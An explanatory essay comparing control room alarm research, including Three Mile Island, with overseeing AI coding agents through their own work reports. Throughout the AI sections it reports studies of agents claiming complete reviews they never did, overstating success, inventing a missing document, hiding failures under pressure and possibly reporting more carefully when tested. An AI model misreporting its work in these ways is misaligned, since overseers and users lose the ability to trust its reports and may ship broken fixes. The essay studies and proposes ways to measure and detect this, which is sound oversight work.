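# What control room alarm research teaches about overseeing AI agents that report their own status

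## How control room alarms and AI agent reports work

A control room is where a few people run a refinery, a chemical plant or a power station. They rarely see the process itself. They watch screens of numbers and symbols, listen for alarms, and talk by radio to colleagues out in the plant. For decades engineers and psychologists have studied how people do this job and how they fail at it, for example when alarms arrive faster than anyone can read them or when an instrument gives a wrong reading.

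Overseeing AI agents is similar to the job of an operator, the person who runs an industrial process from a control room. An agent is an AI model that carries out a multi-step task by using tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or an email account. The overseer is the person responsible for watching agents and stepping in. Operators and overseers both depend on telemetry, which is all the signals they use to learn what is happening without seeing it directly. Most of an operator's telemetry comes from instruments, while much of an overseer's is prose the agent itself wrote.

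### From sensor to operator

In a reactor vessel, for example, the pressure sensor may be a thin metal diaphragm that bends as the pressure rises. A transmitter converts the bend into an electric current, conventionally between 4 and 20 milliamps. If the engineers have set the range to 0–10 bar, 4 milliamps stands for 0 bar, 12 for 5 bar, and 20 for 10 bar. The control computer converts the current back into a pressure, sends the number to the display and compares it with a limit, say 8 bar. If the pressure is above the limit, a horn sounds and a line on the alarm list starts to flash. The operator presses a key to acknowledge the alarm, which silences the horn but changes nothing in the plant. The operator then responds, perhaps by cutting the feed or opening a vent.

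The scale starts at 4 milliamps so that the computer can tell a dead instrument from a vessel with no pressure in it. A cut wire carries no current, and zero is outside the range. Other faults are harder to spot. If sludge plugs the short pipe between the vessel and the diaphragm, it traps the old pressure behind the plug. The display then stays at 5 bar while the actual pressure rises past 8, even though the transmitter, computer, display and alarm all work. Designers can also connect an indicator to the wrong signal, as at Three Mile Island in 1979, where a panel light showed the command sent to a relief valve rather than the valve's position.

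### What makes an alarm

Engineers use the word "alarm" narrowly. The usual definition, from the International Society of Automation's alarm management standard, ISA-18.2, is a sound or visible sign that alerts the operator to a malfunction, a deviation or an abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". Insurers and regulators now treat the standard as the minimum expected practice, according to Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021).

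*Alarm Management*, a guide from the process safety consultancy exida, explains that an alarm by definition has to address the operator, so a message meant for an engineer, a maintenance technician or a manager is not an alarm. "Pump stopped" and "valve closed" are status messages, not alarms, when they describe normal conditions. When a reading crosses a limit, a computer can also log data or adjust the process without raising an alarm.

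Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), asks that every alarm have a defined response and that the operator have enough time to complete it before conditions get worse. Engineers therefore have to account for the response time when they set the alarm limit. Suppose the vessel must not exceed 9 bar and the pressure can rise by 0.1 bar a minute. An alarm at 8 bar leaves the operator ten minutes. If the response takes fifteen, engineers have to set the limit at 7.5 bar or lower.

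By this standard, very few of the messages a coding agent sends are alarms. "Task complete" is a status message. A request for permission to run a command needs an answer but reports nothing abnormal. A message that the tests fail and the agent cannot repair them comes closer, if someone has decided what the overseer should do about it and how soon. An overseer who runs agents on their default settings will mostly get status messages, and will have to work out from them whether anything is wrong.

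### What an overseer gets from an agent

An agent works in a loop. The software that runs it passes the model a task, and the model writes a request to use a tool, such as to open a file or run a test. The software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model writes its next request. After a few rounds, or a few hundred, the model stops requesting tools and writes a message to the person who set the task.

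The work report is the message in which the agent describes what it did and found. The tool log records the agent's tool calls and their results. The software that runs the agent writes this log, but the agent has some influence over its contents because it chooses which commands to run. In an environment check, the overseer or a program the overseer controls directly inspects the thing the agent had to change, such as a file, an account or a running service.

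*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which the three differed. A developer's server kept failing because database tables were missing. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables, and reported that they would now exist before other parts of the program looked for them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent looked at the routine again only after the developer objected, and found that it discarded every database instruction it received because each one began with a comment.

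A tool log of that session would show an edit to the code, so someone checking whether the agent had done any work would have found that it had. Only an environment check, in this case restarting the server, showed that the agent's claim about the effect of the edit was false.

In a control room, the nearest equivalent to a work report comes from a field worker who radios in to say that a valve is shut, rather than from an instrument. Operators rely on such calls, but they usually also have a pressure or flow reading that would look odd if the call were mistaken.

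### Why the work report became the main account

One reason is that agents now take on much larger tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, tracks this with a measure it calls the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled people attempt a set of mostly software tasks, and METR records how long each task takes them. METR then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which that predicted chance is 50%.

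In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in November that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks. The rate of growth is more certain than the level. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. In the same analysis, a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

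According to METR, the 27-hour figure measures how hard a task is by how long it would take a person, not how long an agent works alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. Even so, a task that would take a person more than three working days could plausibly keep an agent busy for some hours, with nobody following each step.

Usage data show that such long runs are still rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents, gives a median of about 20 seconds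 for the same product and a 99.9th percentile of 55 minutes. Both sets of figures come from interactive sessions, where the developer is probably at the keyboard. Anthropic's figures end in early 2026, and enough time has passed since then for the time horizon to double more than twice.

The number of agents per person probably matters as much as how long they work unsupervised. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, found that more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. It also found that the share of individual users who handed over at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours had grown nearly tenfold since January. Laurynas Adomaitis, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, describes a colleague who can have seven agent terminals open at once, and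 says a person in that position cannot really see what the different agents are doing. Even if each agent stops every minute or so, one person cannot read seven streams of commands.

Developers also approve fewer individual actions as they gain experience. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they actively monitor the agent and step in when something looks wrong. That seems a fair reading, but this kind of oversight depends on what the user can see while the agent runs.

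Other evidence also suggests that developers keep overseeing agents after handing over a task. Respondents in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, kept monitoring after they delegated, and 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. In *SWE-chat*, users pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. They found that the developers set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it live and reviewed the results, but also took shortcuts, such as treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

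The work report matters most when nobody is watching the agent live. Yang and colleagues conclude that when a developer hands off a task and comes back later, the report is often all the developer reads before accepting the result. An agent that picks up the job in a new session also relies on the records the earlier session left, so the next piece of work can build on a false statement that someone has already accepted.

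### How an agent differs from a gauge

A pressure gauge's faults come from sludge, corrosion, heat or a wrong setting. These causes are unrelated to what the operator hopes to see, and the gauge gains nothing from being believed. A failed gauge can read too high as easily as too low.

Unlike alarms, an agent's reports may be shaped by how the agent was trained. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. If the score depends on how the work looks to the grader, a convincing report can earn a high score even if it is false. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that language models acting as judges can rely on confident closing language. Training could therefore favour reports that sound finished, even if the agent has no intent to deceive.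 The resulting errors would tend to overstate success, and overseers are least likely to check reports of success.

It is hard to tell from outside how strongly this affects any particular commercial agent, but it matters a good deal for what overseers can borrow from control rooms. Much of the control room advice on calibration, second instruments and alarm limits was developed for equipment whose faults do not depend on who is watching. It is unclear which parts of that advice still hold when an agent writes some of its own telemetry and training may have rewarded it for writing persuasively.

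### An invented example

In this invented example, one overseer is responsible for twenty coding agents that maintain a payments service, which charges customers' cards and issues refunds. Each agent delivers ten work reports in an eight-hour day, for a total of 200. Ten of the 200 are seriously false. In one, for instance, an agent claims that a fix for double charging is live when the servers are still running the old version.

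Twenty agents is a lot for one person today, though it may not be for long. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation averages about three agents' worth of continuous work per person. The overseer in the example has more than six times that. The example's error rate of one report in twenty is low compared with the 37% of sampled reports in which Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim, large or small.

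On average, a new report arrives every 2 minutes and 24 seconds, and a seriously false one every 48 minutes. The overseer can open the tool log behind any report or query the payments service directly, but meanwhile the other nineteen agents keep working and their reports pile up. The report about double charging reads much like the 190 that contain no serious falsehood.

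## Finding out how accurate an agent's reports are

Before engineers rely on a pressure transmitter, a technician applies a series of known pressures and records the reading at each one. If the transmitter reads 5.3 bar when the true pressure is 5 bar, the engineers can correct the 0.3 bar error or allow for it when they set the alarm limit.

A team can treat work reports the same way, as an instrument whose error it has to measure first. The payments team's rate of one seriously false report in twenty was an assumption. Researchers have measured actual rates from 3% to 97.5% by comparing reports with tool logs, the final state of the environment and developers' complaints. These studies cover different models and divide by different totals, so a rate is of little use to an overseer who doesn't know what it is a share of.

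### Checking reports against tool logs

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports the most controlled measurement so far, from running a set of tests called OverclaimBench on twelve models. The tests measure overclaims, which are statements in a work report that the agent's own records contradict. For example, an agent overclaims if it says it read a file that it never opened, even if the rest of its work is good.

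Each of the five tasks asks an agent to review a collection of 100 to about 500 files and write a short brief. Three involve code: a security audit of a billing service, a review of an infrastructure configuration, and a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release. In the fourth, the agent vets 240 mathematical proofs, and in the fifth it turns a software team's backlog into a plan. The researchers kept each collection small enough to fit in the models' context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once), so lack of room does not explain a skipped file. The prompt also asks the agent to say how it scoped its review.

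To compute coverage, the researchers' software first found the lines in each file that appear in no other file. It counted a file as touched if at least one of those lines appeared in the result of a tool call. This test is lenient, since one line of a long file is enough. It also credits the agent with anything read by its subagents, which are helpers that the main agent starts for part of the job. A language model then compared each report with the list of touched files and judged whether the agent had admitted the gap in coverage, left it out or claimed a full review.

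Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs. In 67.9% of them, the agent left at least one file untouched. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed a complete review in its report, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading, which gives their headline figure of 80.4% of incomplete runs, or about 55% of all runs.

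The models differed a good deal in how they handled a gap. The percentages below are shares of each model's incomplete runs.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 33% | 8% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
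| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 18% | 9% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 15% | 22% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 4% | 40% | 56% |

An overseer would have to read each model's reports differently. Grok-4.6 rarely claimed a full review that it had not done, but it usually didn't mention the gap, so a report from it that omits coverage should prompt a check of the tool log. Claude Opus 5 always described its coverage, but when its review was incomplete, that description was false more often than not. Within the Claude and GPT families, Smyth and colleagues found no effect of capability on how often an incomplete review came with a misleading report.

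### What the false claims concealed

To find out whether agents that falsely claimed a full review had missed anything important, the researchers planted one to four defects in each collection before any agent saw it. One such defect was a fraud alarm whose response someone had switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects they could have found, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that had touched every file.

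Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, but a reader of their reports would at least have known to look further.

Even the agents that touched every file missed about a third of the defects. This was partly because the test for touching a file was lenient, and in 17.8% of those runs the agent read less than half of the lines. But agents also read defects without noticing them. In a follow-up to the proof task, the researchers gave a model only the faulty file and asked it to sign off the proof. In some runs, the model approved the proof and restated the faulty step in its correct form in its report. It also wrote that every step had a justification, when the faulty step was the only one without any. A coverage check would have passed these reports, because the tool log would show that the model had read the file.

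In a further experiment, the researchers either required or forbade six of the models to use subagents, over 1,200 runs. With subagents, the agents touched more of the files (97.3% on average, up from 86.9%) and reported 69.6% of the planted defects, up from 49.9%. Among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. But far fewer reviews were incomplete, so misleading reports fell from 46% of all runs to about 31%. Someone who reads every report would therefore be better off with subagents, but if they already know that a review is incomplete, they should trust the report's account of it less than they would without subagents.

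These rates come from demanding reviews. The researchers designed the tasks to stress thoroughness, because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour, and refined them mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. A team whose agents mostly make small edits shouldn't expect two thirds of its jobs to be incomplete.

### Reports from ordinary coding sessions

Yang and colleagues studied reports that developers had received during real work. They drew 500 sessions at random from *SWE-chat* and took one report from each where they could, which gave them 435 work reports. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the conversation and tool records that came before it, and a second verified the result. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it clearly went beyond what the records established. The lack of a test did not by itself make a claim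 unfaithful.

The 37% quoted earlier comes from this sample, in which 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim and 100 contained two or more. When the researchers could not settle a claim from the records, they did not count it against the report, so the true share may be higher. The 37% and OverclaimBench's 55% measure different things, because the standard used here is broader and includes small errors and claims that merely lack support.

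To see what kinds of false claim agents make, Yang and colleagues used a separate collection of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. They sorted these into four categories, with some claims in more than one:

- Overstated task success accounted for 69.3%. One agent tested a plugin on its own against a stand-in for the real program, and reported that the plugin should start normally. It hung the next time the user tried it.
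- Misreported observations accounted for 13.3%. An agent wrote that the number of pending tasks had gone from 6 to 14 when the folder held ten.
- Faulty technical explanations accounted for 12.4%. An agent investigating silent audio named one component as the cause, though nothing it had observed singled that component out.
- Misattributed evidence accounted for 8.3%. An agent reported that a fix was live and healthy in production, but the health check had covered the previous version.

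The 69.3% is a share of the challenged claims, not of the 435 sampled reports. A claim entered this collection only if a user noticed the problem and the agent conceded it, which probably favours errors that show up quickly, like a plugin that hangs. Misattributed evidence may be more common than 8.3% suggests, because a health check on the wrong version looks the same as one on the right version.

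The challenged claims also indicate how much work a false report creates once somebody catches it. On average, sorting out the problem took another 4.3 user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three messages and about five and a half minutes, so a few long cases pull the averages up. The recorded time excludes the user's time spent reading, thinking and typing. If the payments team's ten seriously false reports a day resembled these cases, sorting out all of them would take about 43 extra messages and two hours of agent time every day.

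### Why complaints are a poor measure

Counting how often people complain about false reports would take less work. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, with 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 software projects. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, and kept 16,118 of them. In 22.58% of these, the agent had misreported its own work.

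The 22.58% is a share of episodes and cannot be converted into a share of sessions or reports. One session can contain several episodes and another none. The study also counts an episode only if the developer objected in the conversation, so it misses cases where the developer believed a false report or fixed the problem without mentioning it.

Tang and colleagues also found that inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. The overall rate of episodes per user message fell over the same period, so the growing share doesn't necessarily mean more false reports. The growth was also not statistically significant within either type of product they studied, code editors or command-line agents. Misreporting was more common in command-line episodes (26.66%) than in code editor episodes (20.36%), and the command-line sessions came mostly from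 the later months, so some of the apparent growth may reflect the shift toward command-line agents.

For *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 4,367 that described an agent failing to carry out a delegated task as the user expected. These posts contained 6,623 separate failures. In 10.3% of the failures, the agent had misreported its own actions. The figure rises to 17.3% when it includes related failures, in which the agent misstated what files existed, what tools it had or what a source said.

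Mittal and colleagues say that these shares do not show how common each failure is, and their survey of 73 experienced agent users supports this. Between 14 and 17 users rated each type of failure, and the number who had experienced it was unrelated to how often it came up on Reddit. Users also expected the failures they considered most severe, including misreported actions, to be the hardest to notice. A count of complaints is therefore likely to be least complete for the false reports an overseer would most want to know about.

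### When the agent has already failed

Other studies examine what agents report after a known failure. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks in which they had disabled a tool, supplied an irrelevant file or asked for a document that did not exist. When the agents could not open the file they needed, GPT-4.1 answered without mentioning the problem in 27.5% of cases and Kimi-K2 in 97.5%. Some agents made up the missing document, saved it and presented it as the download. The researchers counted an agent as honest if it said it was guessing.

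These models came out in 2025 or earlier, and developers have replaced most of them. Guo and colleagues' finding about the instructions may stay relevant longer. They report that agents concealed failures more often when the task demanded a strict output format. A team that wants to hear about failures should probably include a place for them in its report template.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) used existing tests that check the final state of a simulated environment to find runs where the agent claimed success but had failed. In most of the customer service tasks, agents claimed success in 45–48% of failed runs. Among coding agents that gave an explicit verdict on their own work, the figure was 75.8%.

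In simulated telecom support it was 3%. The simulated customer there can also act on the system, for instance by changing a setting on the phone. The difference may arise because the customer sees whether the phone works, which would make it harder for the agent to end the conversation with a false claim. If so, this is encouraging for overseers who can arrange for someone or something to see the result.

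Pressure also seems to affect how accurate an agent's reports are. *AgentDecept* (2026) pairs 477 tasks that put the agent under some form of pressure with matching versions that do not, so that a difference between the two can be attributed to the pressure. Across nine models, misleading reports were concentrated in tasks with instructions from an authority and in tasks with corrupted tools or files. They were not consistently more common in longer runs.

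All of these studies look for reports that are too favourable. An overseer deciding which reports to open also needs to know whether agents err in the other direction. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, has some evidence. The records contradicted nine of the final reports, all of which had claimed completion. They contradicted none of the 21 reports in which agents admitted partial completion or failure. With so few of these reports, their true error rate could still be as high as 13%. But the result fits what the first section suggested about training, and it would make sense for an overseer with little time to spend it on claims of success.

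### What developers measure themselves

For most major models, developers publish a system card, which describes the tests they ran before release. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviour found in coding traffic. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents without verifying them.

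The newest model with any result here is Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that it is less likely than earlier Claude models to falsely claim it has completed a task. The card also rates it less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to assert something false when it judges the harm to be low.

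A developer's figure can also differ greatly from an outsider's. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5, gives the model a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries, against 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. In OverclaimBench, Fable 5 gave a misleading report in 40 of 100 runs. Both figures for Fable 5 may be right, because they come from different tasks with different definitions. The payments team can't use either to determine how often Fable 5 would misreport a change to the refund code.

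Improvements on one kind of task may not carry over to another. After its o3 model made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI trained a later model, GPT-5, on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that work, but Smyth and colleagues found that 93.6% of the reviews these models left incomplete in OverclaimBench came with a misleading report. One possible reason is that the reviews were long and tedious but not impossible. Models released since then, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, may do better or worse.

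### What the rates say about intent

None of these studies shows that an agent meant to mislead anyone, even though some of them use the word "deception". The definition that Guo and colleagues give makes this clear. Let *g* be the goal, *R* the final report and *τ* the full record of what the agent did. A function Φ gives 1 if a task looks complete and 0 if it does not. Deception, in their sense, occurs when

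Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(*τ*, *g*),

that is, when the task looks complete from the report but not from the record. Nothing in the inequality refers to what the agent knew or wanted. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, take over the same comparison but drop the word, and describe the result as a mismatch between report and record.

Several causes could produce the same mismatch. An agent may lose track of which files it has opened, or repeat a subagent's claim without checking it. Training may have rewarded reports that sound finished. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always did the work it reported, in which case training never distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. An agent could also misreport strategically, to avoid correction. The matched tasks in *AgentDecept* come closest to testing for a motive because they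 can show that pressure changes what an agent reports, but pressure could make an agent careless as well as evasive.

An overseer can measure how often an agent's reports are wrong without knowing whether the errors are intentional, just as a technician can find that a gauge reads high without knowing why. Intent matters more for whether the measured rate will hold outside the test. A gauge reads the same on the test bench as in the plant, whereas an agent might report more carefully when it recognises a test. For this reason, Smyth and colleagues tried to make their prompts look like ordinary work, and they point out that their rates would be too low if models overclaim more when they believe nobody is watching.

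### Getting software to do the checking

Checking reports by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out the claims in a report and compare each one with the agent's records. On 2,356 claims they had already labelled by hand, they compared FaithDetector with the same model when it could search the same records but was given only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims.

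FaithDetector found 87% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60% for the baseline. Its flags were right 91% of the time, compared with 79% for the baseline. Yang and colleagues take the harmonic mean of these two measures, called F1, for unfaithful claims and again for faithful claims. They then average the two F1 scores to get macro-F1, which was 93.06% for FaithDetector and 80.42% for the baseline.

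The same kind of tool did badly in Advani's tests, which measured how well five language models detected false success. The tests used AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. No model scored above 0.65 on the customer service tasks, because the models relied on signs such as confident closing language. A much simpler program that only weighs which words appear scored 0.83 on those tasks and 0.95 on the coding tasks.

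The two results are hard to compare because the models, tasks and scores all differ. FaithDetector probably benefits from having to find a supporting record for each claim separately, which makes a confident tone less likely to sway its verdict. But its accuracy is limited by what the records contain. If the tool log in the database example had contained nothing about the discarded instructions, reading it would not have exposed the false claim. Yang and colleagues also warn that their labels may share some of the detector's errors.

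### How a team can measure its own agents

Since the rates depend so much on the model and the task, a team has to measure its own. The payments team could start by defining a seriously false report. It could count a report as seriously false if someone who believed it would accept, deploy or build on work that doesn't exist. The team also needs a category for claims that nobody can confirm or refute, or the people checking will count them as true.

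Next, the team draws reports at random from ordinary work, before anyone has read them. If it checks only the reports that looked suspicious, it will miss inaccurate ones that looked convincing. For each sampled report, a person lists the claims that matter and compares them with the tool log, then verifies any claim about an effect by checking the environment. For example, if the report says that the fix for double charging is live, the person checks which version the servers are running. A second person should check some of the same reports independently, to find out how often the two disagree.

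The sample size limits how precisely the team can estimate the rate of false reports. If it checks 100 reports and finds five seriously false, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. With 20 false reports out of 400, the range narrows to between 3% and 8%. Finding no false reports in a sample of 60 would only rule out rates above about 5%. At ten minutes a report, 100 checks take almost 17 hours, which the team could spread over two working weeks by checking ten reports a day. That is still much less work than opening all 200 reports every day.

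A detector like FaithDetector could extend the sample to more claims than the team can check by hand, provided the team still hand-checks some of the claims it passes and some of those it flags. In the test by Yang and colleagues, about 91 of every 100 flags would have been real problems, and the detector would have missed another 14. Those proportions will differ for other agents and kinds of work.

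The team should record what share of all reports are seriously false, and what share of the reports on unfinished tasks are. Suppose its agents leave 15 of the day's 200 tasks unfinished, and report five of them as unfinished and ten as complete. Then 5% of all reports are seriously false, as are 67% of the reports on unfinished tasks. If a new model leaves only six tasks unfinished but reports five of them as complete, the first rate halves to 2.5% while the second rises to 83%. The overseer can use the first rate to estimate how many false reports to expect in a day, and the second to estimate how likely the agent is to admit a failure.

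Both rates go out of date, so the team would need to measure them again whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the report template. It would also need to keep separate figures for different kinds of work, because in OverclaimBench the same model's results varied strongly between tasks. The team can also plant a few known defects to learn about failures that neither the agent nor the person checking would have noticed.

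## Tracing each indicator to what it measures

The payments team may know that one report in twenty is seriously false, but it still has to find out which ones. To do that, it needs signals that change when a claim is false, and many signals that look suitable do not change. The best-known example from a control room is the relief valve light at Three Mile Island. The light worked as designed throughout the accident, but the crew misinterpreted it for more than two hours.

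### A light that showed a command

The second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, heated water under enough pressure to keep it liquid. A tank called the pressurizer, with water at the bottom and steam at the top, kept the pressure steady. A relief valve on top of the tank let off steam when the pressure got too high. If that valve stuck open, the operators could stop the flow by closing a backup called the block valve.

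At 2,255 psi (about 155 bar), the control system supplied power to a solenoid, an electromagnet that opened the relief valve. At 2,205 psi it cut the power, and the valve was supposed to close. The panel light was on only while the solenoid had power. A dark light therefore meant that the system had commanded the valve to close, whether or not the valve had moved.

The plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, had added this light a year earlier, after the relief valve stuck open. The light was meant to help with this fault, but its designers connected it to a signal that stays the same when the valve sticks.

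Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The steam generators then carried less heat away from the reactor, so the pressure rose, the relief valve opened, and the reactor shut itself down. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had fallen far enough for the valve to close. The light went out, but the valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, the reactor lost about 32,000 gallons of cooling water, more than a third of the system's capacity, through the open valve and a line the operators were using to drain water. As much as two thirds of the core eventually stood above the water.

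In the first seconds, an operator also noted that the emergency pumps for the steam generators were running. Valves further along the pipes were shut, so no water reached the generators for eight minutes. Two lights on the panel correctly showed that the valves were shut, but a maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. The delay did little damage in itself, but it distracted the crew from the open relief valve.

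### The evidence the crew explained away

Several other readings pointed to the open valve. The valve's discharge pipe had a temperature sensor, and one emergency procedure gave 200°F (93°C) as the sign of an open valve. Another called for operators to close the block valve at 130°F (54°C). On the morning of the accident, the recorded temperature reached 285°F (141°C).

But the pipe had been running hot for weeks because the relief valve or another one leaked slightly. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, had seen about 198°F in past logs and remembered readings just over 200°F. He recalled about 230°F during the accident and attributed it to heat left over from when the valve had opened. That explanation was reasonable for the first few minutes. After that, the crew could have checked it by watching whether the temperature fell, since escaping steam would have kept the pipe hot. If Metropolitan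 Edison had followed its own 130°F rule, the block valve would already have been shut and the stuck relief valve could not have drained the reactor.

At 4:11 an alarm signalled high water in the sump, a pit at the bottom of the building that houses the reactor. The discharge had filled its drain tank and overflowed. The gauges for that tank were on a panel behind the main console, where the operators could not see them from their usual positions. Soon afterwards a colleague in another building phoned Edward Frederick, one of the two control room operators, to report more than six feet of water in the sump, and the control room computer showed the same figure. Frederick didn't know where the water came from, and he recommended stopping the sump pumps in case they were sending radioactive water out of the building. The crew did not connect the water with a valve they believed was shut.

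The crew also misread the pressurizer's water level, which they used to judge how much water the whole reactor system held. Within a minute of the start, the level was rising although the pressure was falling. The crew had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, so about four and a half minutes into the accident, Frederick shut down one of the two emergency pumps replacing the lost water and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. Together they had been supplying about 1,000. About a minute later, the pressure was so low that water in the reactor started to boil. The steam pushed water out of the reactor and up into the pressurizer, so the level there kept rising while the whole system was losing water. The operators took the high level to mean that there was plenty of water and began to drain some off.

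The gauge accurately measured the level in one tank. The operators' inference from it was valid only while the reactor contained no steam. George Kunder, a technical superintendent who arrived at about 4:45, said he had never seen the level so high while the pressure was low.

All of this reached the crew amid about 100 alarms in the first few minutes. Craig Faust, the other operator, later said he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel because it gave them no useful information. A shift supervisor testified that even in normal operation the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit, so operators had little reason to be surprised by a few more.

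The Essex Corporation, a firm that specialised in how people use equipment, evaluated the control room for an inquiry by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, which published the evaluation as NUREG/CR-1270. According to conclusions quoted by Derivan in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, Essex found that the displays inundated operators with information and left them to work out what was meaningful. For example, the operators could have inferred that the valve was stuck only by combining information about the pipe temperature, the sump and the mismatch between pressure and level.

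The crew closed the block valve at 6:22 a.m., but it is still unclear who thought of doing so. During a conference call at about 6 a.m., an engineer from the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, asked whether the valve was shut, and Kunder sent someone to find out. Frederick testified once that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing it, and another time that the crew could think of nothing else to try.

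### The same fault at Davis-Besse

Mike Derivan was interested in the accident because he had faced the same fault eighteen months earlier. On 24 September 1977 he was shift supervisor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The NRC's *Current Events* (1977) describes how a spurious signal cut off the water to one steam generator, and the resulting rise in pressure opened the relief valve. The valve's control circuit was missing a relay, so the valve rapidly opened and closed nine times, then stuck open on the tenth. Pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 psi before the crew found the open valve and shut the block valve.

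The crew took between 21 and 24 minutes from the first fault. Babcock & Wilcox's *Report on Depressurization Event* (1977) gives the start as 21:34 and has two accounts of the closing, one putting it at about 21:55 and the other at 21:58. It also shows that the crew stopped the emergency injection pumps at 21:40, about three minutes after the pumps had started, which was the same mistake the Three Mile Island crew would later make. Soon afterwards, steam formed in the reactor and the pressurizer level rose off the top of the scale.

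Derivan recalls that about 300 of the control room's 800 or so alarms were flashing within five minutes. The two crews therefore had similar training and a similar flood of alarms. He credits the difference partly to a slow period in the middle of the event. His operators were handling the smaller problems and his boss had taken over a panel, so he could stand back and think about how the pressure and the level were related. It was also his first reactor shutdown at a commercial plant, and he grew suspicious when it didn't go as it had in training.

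This is one participant's recollection, written more than 35 years later. His crew also had more time than the crew at Three Mile Island, though they still had to work out that the valve was open. Their reactor was running at under 10% of full power, compared with 97% at Three Mile Island, so it had much less leftover heat to boil the water away.

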